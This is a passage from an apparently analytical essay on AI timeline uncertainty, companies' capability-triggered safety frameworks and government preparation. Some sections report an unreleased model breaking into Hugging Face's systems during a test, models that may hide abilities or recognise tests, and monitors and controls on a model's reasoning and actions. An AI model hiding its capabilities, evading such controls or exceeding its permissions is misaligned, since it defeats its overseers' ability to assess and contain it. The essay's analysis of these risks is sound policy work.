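Governments may not act on a warning. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, without dramatic changes in policy. They recommend clear triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research, but they advise against making the response automatic. Their caution is understandable, since nobody can specify the right threshold or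 response far ahead. But without an automatic response, a government that ignored earlier milestones could hold a review and still ignore the next one.

### Real options

With a real option, the business version of a financial option, someone pays a limited amount now for the right, but not the obligation, to do something bigger later. In the original table, building capacity is an option with a price of 5. The government loses the 5 if AGI comes late, but if AGI comes early, it uses the option and pays 40 instead of 100.

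*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how firms adopt AI and compares three choices. A firm can deploy a system at once, at a cost it cannot recover. It can wait, which keeps the choice open, but it then learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. Or it can run a pilot for a limited cost and deploy later only if that looks profitable. For the government, the equivalent of a pilot is a small team of testers. After two years of work, the government would know which tests are informative and which companies cooperate, which it could not learn by waiting.

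Not every small first step is an option, though. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that the holder of an option needs a credible right to act, a limit on the possible loss, and a real decision to make later. The inspectorate could easily lack the right to act. If companies can block the emergency bill, the government will have paid for testers but be unable to act on what they find.

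Real options theory usually favours delay, because a firm that cannot recover its money should wait for more information before spending it. But the harm from AI may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act early. Economists face the same conflict over climate change. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, whereas slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Studies with realistic figures usually support acting early.

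AI does not fit neatly into either case. People quickly learn what current models can do but learn slowly about when AGI will come, and AI systems change much faster than the climate. This seems to favour acting early on measures that need few resources, but it is a weaker guide to measures that need many.

The right moment also depends on where the information comes from. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from developing or deploying a technology on a larger scale, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Learning by doing may lead people to irreversibly scale up something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. The government's restriction would allow more time for learning by waiting but prevent much of the learning by doing, because some dangers may only show up in models that nobody has built yet.

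A related question is whether to pause for safety research now or later, when stronger AI could help with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this with a stock of safety knowledge, S, and a level of capability, F. The hazard at any moment is h(F) × e^(−S), so each extra unit of knowledge cuts the hazard by about 63%. Research adds to S, perhaps faster as AI improves, but advances in capability reduce S by making old results obsolete.

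An early pause protects more of the path of AI development, but a later one produces knowledge that is more current when it matters most. In the model, the pause should come first unless stronger AI systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge would have lost value. Even then, the hazards in the meantime may outweigh the gain from waiting. For the inspectorate, this suggests funding people before test methods, because a good tester's skills probably stay useful longer than any particular test.

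### Is it worse to prepare too little than too much?

Many people who want governments to act soon argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early, an argument Sarma and colleagues set out before giving the case against it. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s has only bought its expertise and test facilities early, and it can use them in the meantime.

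In the worked example, this asymmetry keeps the lower threshold for building capacity low. Building capacity saves 60 if AGI comes early and wastes 5 if it comes late, so it beats waiting even when the chance of early arrival is only one in twelve.

The case against giving early dates extra weight is that the loss of 5 assigned to capacity in the late case may be too low. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Rules that come too soon favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and may hold back defensive uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that these harms are spread thinly and arrive late, so people underrate them compared with a vivid disaster, and that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. If the loss in the late case is really 25, capacity has the lowest expected loss only when p is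 between about 0.29 and 0.64.

They also worry that the argument has no natural stopping point, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any safety spending. This seems true of the argument as people often make it, but the example does have one. Moving from capacity to restriction saves another 20 if AGI comes early and costs another 55 if it comes late, so the possible loss is now larger than the possible saving. The argument therefore supports cheap preparation much better than it supports a ban.

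The reviewers recommend looking for measures that would be useful across many futures, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends giving policymakers the resources for early action that they can scale up and adjust as conditions change. The reviewers think other policies make sense only for some dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it is not.

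One proposal is to use different timelines for different problems. For dangerous capabilities, officials would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers could wait until the effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but governments would have to start preparing it earlier because retraining and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. Its proponents admit that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. That favours measures a government can finish quickly.

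### Which choices depend on the date?

If the same measures are useful across most dates, people may be spending too much effort on forecasting. Miles Brundage (2022) made this case in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* while working on policy at OpenAI. He thought that surveys and forecasts had already served their main purpose of showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that slightly better evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade those who remained unconvinced.

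His most interesting evidence was his own experience. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this did little to help them prepare. They still had to examine each system once it existed, find risks they could not have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations. Most of what needed doing, such as better risk assessment, serious regulation and getting competent people into government, was urgent on any reasonable timeline.

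Brundage made an exception for extremes, such as one year versus a hundred. A reader of his essay suggested very large spending as another exception. A technology that takes 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage accepted that funding on that scale could depend on the date, and said he would probably mention it if he rewrote the essay.

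Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, disagreed more broadly a few months later. He argued that a difference of more than a couple of years in when AGI arrives should change what people do, and he used 2030 as his dividing line. If AGI came before then, one of the few companies already trying to build it would probably succeed, and most national legislation would come too late. In that case, he favoured working directly with those companies and with senior researchers. If AGI came later, he expected more companies, and governments too, to be competing to build it, with a better chance that China would lead. Training students, working with national governments and building a safety community in China would then have time to produce results.

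Some of this is out of date. Campos advised people who expected AGI soon not to publicise its risks widely, in case governments noticed how powerful it was and joined the race, but its power is no longer much of a secret. His basic point still holds for any measure with a long lead time. A programme that takes ten years to train its first specialists is very useful if AGI arrives in 2045 and almost useless if it arrives in 2028.

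Campos also thought that short timelines justify riskier strategies, since there is less time to try safe ones first. That reasoning holds only for someone who is nearly certain of an early date. Anyone less certain also has to consider the damage a failed gamble would do if AGI came later and people still needed the trust or money it had used up.

Brundage's argument was probably stronger in 2022 than it is now. He mostly considered dates that were neither very near nor very far, for which the sensible actions overlap. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, so his exception for very near and very far dates now covers much of the disagreement. He still seems right about the large group of measures that are cheap and generally useful.

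### Spreading effort across dates

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for the whole distribution of timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is widely associated with very early dates, at the time gave a 28% chance of it arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% in all later ones. Under that forecast, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

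Ord warns officials against two easy mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares officials who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears, which will probably not happen until AGI is almost here and only crude responses remain.

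Ord recommends a portfolio instead of a plan built around one date. He thinks governments and universities should do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. People who already work on AI risk may instead be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. This result depends heavily on the 20% estimate. At a 60% chance, which would not be extreme among the forecasters with the earliest dates, the book keeps only 40%, and it would have to be two and a half times as valuable as a project with immediate effects to be equally worthwhile.

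The probability of each date is only part of the calculation, because effort may achieve more in some futures than in others. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on the forum version of Ord's essay, *broad timelines*. He thinks most people should concentrate on early dates because fewer people are working on them, the risk is higher, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. He also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AGI comes early.

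Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt this. With more time, people working on AI risk can recruit, raise money and understand the problem better. The note also estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

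The note concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the early case, while funders may achieve more in the middle case because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. The note is presented as rough, and its estimates of how valuable the future will be are highly speculative. But the distinction between researchers who can act now and funders who need time is sensible and does not depend on those estimates.

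A career example in the newsletter Multiplier shows how much these weights matter. Someone is considering a master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. If they treat the end of 2033 as a deadline, the two options tie, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equals seven years of ordinary work.

Suppose instead that they assign 15% of the importance of decisions about AI to the years before 2029, 45% to 2029 to 2036, and 40% to later years, when the degree no longer makes a difference. For the years up to 2036, going straight to work scores 15 + 45 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. If work before 2029 counts three times as much and work after 2036 a third as much, to reflect when effort achieves most, the shares become roughly 44%, 43% and 13%. Going straight to work then scores 87 and the degree 60.

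The multipliers of three and one third changed the degree from a narrow win to a clear loss, with no change in the forecast. The newsletter's author took them from survey answers to a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong. A student has to choose despite this uncertainty. A ministry has an easier problem because it can send some of its staff to study and have the others start work immediately.

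## How do companies tie decisions to capabilities instead of dates?

A company can plan for AGI without predicting when it will arrive by deciding in advance what it will do when its models reach a particular capability. People who work on AI policy call this an if-then commitment. It has four parts: a capability, a test for that capability, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is not ready.

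For biological weapons, the capability might be giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a weapon that could kill on a large scale. The company tests each new model for this capability. If the tests find it, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers and tightens security to prevent theft of the model. It doesn't release the model until those protections work.

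A rule tied to capabilities works the same way in 2027 as in 2040, but companies still need forecasts. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a company that starts only after a worrying test result will finish too late.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the features these policies share.

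### The three frameworks

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment |
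| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | Google's internal governance bodies |
| If safeguards are missing | Anthropic promises delay only in certain competitive situations | High: no release. Critical: OpenAI must also reduce the risk during development | No general release until a governance body accepts the safety argument |
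| Who may amend it | The board, on a proposal from the CEO and the officer, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders, with board oversight | Google |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to also approve the risk report when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area where OpenAI's framework has had its most visible effect.

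Each company decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. All three have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. When OpenAI published its 2025 version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote the same year that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

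AI companies differ widely on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A promise to match the industry's general standard would therefore guarantee little.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company had already loosened some of the details. In October 2024, it decided that an early sign of autonomous ability would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter protections. It also began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because it had found the shorter interval led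 to rushed tests. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Under the May 2025 version, the security standard did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company expects to achieve alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that if one responsible developer paused while careless rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen,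 but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In Version 3.4, Anthropic firmly promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

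Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in that case, and Anthropic thinks it would also do the least good. The company can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the policy does not cover.

Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would weaken their commitments too. In a forum debate, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as conditional on what rivals did, and called the change "massive". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also saw the change as abandoning commitments.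 He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, defended it. Karnofsky thinks specific commitments were a mistake to begin with, and prefers ambitious public goals.

The argument about careless rivals seems sound, since one company's pause does not stop the others. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when keeping the promise required little sacrifice. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for AI research. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but Anthropic dropped the promise at about the time it might have started to constrain the company.

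On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's revised policy, meeting the threshold commits the company to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and systematically test its models' goals. If it redacts its next risk report heavily, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version. It does not have to stop training or releasing models unless one of the two competitive situations applies. Anthropic would find it hard to show that no competitor is close while OpenAI is releasing models of similar strength.

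Anthropic nevertheless did more than the policy required. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can choose to end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants development to slow down.

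### One threshold from warning to release

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case so far of a threshold affecting a major product. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

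On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The 2025 version also called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI therefore had to set the standard for those safeguards when it already had a model that might need to meet it.

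The company isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It suspended internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

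OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026). It limited access to the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some of organisations' legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses.

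*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published by the security firm Irregular around the launch, gave mixed evidence about the model's rating. The model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. But neither model solved any challenge in the firm's top category, "Elite".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured gains in Anthropic's models too. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Since abilities are improving this fast, OpenAI seems to have been right to act in August without waiting for certainty.

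The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, but OpenAI's own leaders judged whether 27 days of extra work between the warning and the release was enough. The company has since added another kind of check. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that engineers make in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

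By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that includes safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Under a threshold rule, a developer has to act once a test suggests that its model has a dangerous ability. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the risk is acceptable before it goes further, even if no test has suggested such an ability. This puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, as the precautionary principle does. But the developer still judges its own argument unless it lets outsiders do so.

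### Abilities that tests miss

In the summer of 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led OpenAI to tighten its controls. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the model responsible was below the level at which OpenAI's strictest rules applied.

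Tests can also understate what a model can do. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further limits to the company's evidence. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and they might change suddenly as they get larger.

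Automated AI research is especially hard to catch in time because faster progress shows up in the models only after the research that produced it. Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, by then. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

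The companies mainly respond to slow evidence by acting before they are sure. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out the Critical level, and Anthropic's threshold counts expected as well as observed progress. This is sensible, but it makes the rule depend on forecasts again. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company redacted them from METR's published assessment and did not specify the models or dates in its filing.

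### Thresholds that are hard to define

Anthropic's definition of a doubled pace is stricter than it may sound. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, the combined improvement is 9 times. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Progress must also be twice as fast as the company's best extended run without much help from AI, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change. Doubling researchers' productivity may not be enough, because it may not double the pace of progress.

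Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but something else slows it down and the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic reasoned that there would be less reason to expect runaway acceleration in such cases. That is a defensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but someone worried about losing human oversight of AI research might want these cases to count. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

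OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with a much larger sum of money at stake.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained terms that depended on the arrival of AGI. Willison (2026) traces these terms through the companies' announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when that had happened, so that no investor would control a technology OpenAI had promised to use for everyone's benefit.

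OpenAI's Charter provides no test for its phrase "most economically valuable work", so OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI in 2023, The Information reported in December 2024. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

That figure was easier to check than the Charter's wording, but it measured earnings rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a useful product that fell well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn little from it at first. The new definition also made the clause much safer for Microsoft, which would lose its rights only once the technology could pay investors in full.

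In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments also depended on the verdict. But Microsoft would keep access to models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived first, so a declaration mattered less than it had in 2019.

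A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the process unchanged. On 27 April, the companies announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

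OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a capability trigger with dates, whereas the safety frameworks tie decisions to capabilities. Dates are easier for two companies to plan around and don't require anyone to prove that AGI exists. The change also removed the one large commercial consequence that OpenAI had attached to AGI.

In September, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported the slogan OpenAI used to launch the model. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, but by September the payments no longer depended on such a declaration.

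OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect a sudden moment when AI became world-changing, but now sees the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems". If so, a contract that changes completely on one day was badly designed. A threshold for a particular ability, such as attacking well-defended computer systems, is easier to test and to connect to a particular safeguard.

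### Rules that a company can rewrite

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Companies can make their rules stricter when they revise them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes tighter isolation and permissions across OpenAI's research systems, and the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it prepared the revised rules. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rules. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped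 requiring that all regular staff see the complete risk reports. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest lightly redacted copies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend revising their policies as necessary. OpenAI built revision into its framework to avoid "ossifying" as particular safety methods become obsolete, and Anthropic calls its policy a living document. Some revision is needed, since tests written for the models of 2023 would reveal little about those of 2026. But a company may also want to change a rule that is working as intended because it has become expensive.

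Anthropic's board must approve changes, and the company publishes every version with a list of what it altered. Outsiders can therefore trace and criticise the nine versions since 2023. However, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object. A waiting period before Anthropic loosens any rule would be a fairly easy improvement, with an exception for rules that turn out to be dangerous.

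The companies also say they want rules they could not rewrite alone. OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements tied to capabilities, and Amodei has proposed a law with required risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. Californian and European law already impose some obligations, and OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet them. Companies can still lobby over what those laws contain.

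## What can governments prepare in advance?

Legislatures writing binding safety rules for AI companies don't know what the models of 2028 will be able to do, but they can start on the work that takes longest: hiring people who understand the models, securing a legal right to information about them, and deciding who may act on that information.

### The case for radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest argument for starting with the capacity to regulate AI. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. They want governments to hold back from restricting AI developers for now, but to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on becoming able to regulate well later.

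Winter and Bullock argue against the libertarian proposal to leave AI to existing laws and voluntary standards. They have some sympathy for it, and think that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. But nobody wants private individuals to buy nuclear weapons freely, and AI powerful enough to transform society would also have military uses. They add that an unprepared government will regulate clumsily once it becomes alarmed, which would hurt both companies and the public. This second argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology.

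They also reject the strict precautionary principle, because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Authoritarian states would continue the research, and advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics. Rules for poorly understood technologies also become outdated quickly. Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

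The case against early restriction depends partly on optimism about AI. Winter and Bullock's preview page for *Radical Optionality* lists an assumption that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay omits this from its list of premises but still relies on a rule of thumb that new technologies usually benefit society in the long run. Someone who expects the next generation of models to be catastrophic has little reason to accept that rule. Winter and Bullock reply that such a person should still support their measures because a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

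Proponents of radical optionality count "anticipatory governance" among the approaches they oppose, but they use the term to mean predicting a technology's course and regulating ahead of it. Guston's version doesn't rely on prediction, and by his definition radical optionality is a form of anticipatory governance, though with much less public deliberation.

### Information, staff and flexible rules

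Winter and Bullock would begin by having companies publish some information and report the more sensitive part confidentially to a government agency. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their account, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

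Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect those who tell a government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if their employer has broken no law. That matters because releasing a dangerous AI model may be legal.

The essay treats recruitment as the most important task. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish the American centre in law and give it more money and a wider mandate. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

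Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that public evaluators use tests with new questions every month, because annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s. They also recommend tests that evaluators keep secret from developers. But skilled testers also need access to the models. In a 2024 survey of European experts, one respondent complained that companies had promised the UK early access for testing and then not provided it. A legal right of access may therefore help evaluators more than a larger budget would.

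Other proposals include security standards to prevent the theft of models, channels for sharing test results with allies, and legal definitions that an agency can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why the ability to update definitions matters. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but a cost threshold fixed in statute would still have become outdated quickly.

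### Do the premises hold?

Winter and Bullock's argument has four premises. The first is that there is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Current forecasts make this easy to accept. Even the expert panel whose median date for AGI falls after 2050 implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Slow adoption could delay the effects, but the premise requires only a real possibility.

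They also assume profound uncertainty about what such AI will do and how to govern it. That described the situation better when they published in April 2026 than it does now. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face's systems, so harm from AI hacking is no longer speculative. Uncertainty about other dangers is a poor reason to delay rules on AI hacking.

The claim that a technology with both civilian and military uses will need some government oversight is hard to dispute, mainly because "some" could mean very little. It doesn't show that oversight should fall on developers instead of on people who misuse their models. The best reason to include developers is that they may discover a dangerous ability before anyone has used it.

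Evidence is mixed on whether governments need years to build the capacity to oversee AI. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. But Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and published test results the following May. A well-funded government can apparently assemble a team of testers within a year, while legal powers take longer.

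The conclusion also requires that these measures barely slow innovation. That is plausible for reports that a few rich companies mostly write already, but less plausible for audits. Winter and Bullock argue that spending would be justified even with a 95% chance of wasting it. This follows only if spending that isn't wasted reduces risk substantially, and "some positive impact" could be tiny. Political capital is also scarce, so a government that uses it to pass a weak reporting law may have less left for a stronger one. These objections weaken the case for "almost unlimited", but not for the cheap measures.

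### Emergency powers

A government with more power over AI could abuse that power, so Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for a lawful negotiating position. They acknowledge that a real emergency might require the same actions, such as forcing a company to change a model.

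In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot rule out abuse of new powers. A reader replied that the timing was bad because the US Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader doubted that an agency under such political control could build the expert staff the proposal needs.

Without emergency powers, government testers might find that a model can disable power grids and have no clear way to stop its release the following week. The inspectorate would have the same problem if companies blocked its emergency bill. A narrow power to delay one model for 30 days, with written reasons and rapid court review, would solve most of this problem. It would be harder to abuse than a general emergency power, although no such limit works against a government that ignores its courts.

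### One ministry in three futures

Governments also use AI themselves. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes the Adaptive Public-Sector Frontier AI Governance Framework for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Under this framework, an institution's arrangements should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at roughly its current rate or accelerates substantially. The framework has six layers, which the table applies to an invented welfare ministry that wants to use AI to help with disability claims.

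| Layer | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Capability intelligence | Tests new models on 500 old claims and records how much of a claim each can handle alone |
| Risk tiering | Sorts uses by type of harm, sector and how easily staff can reverse an error: drafting a letter is low-risk, refusing a claim is high-risk |
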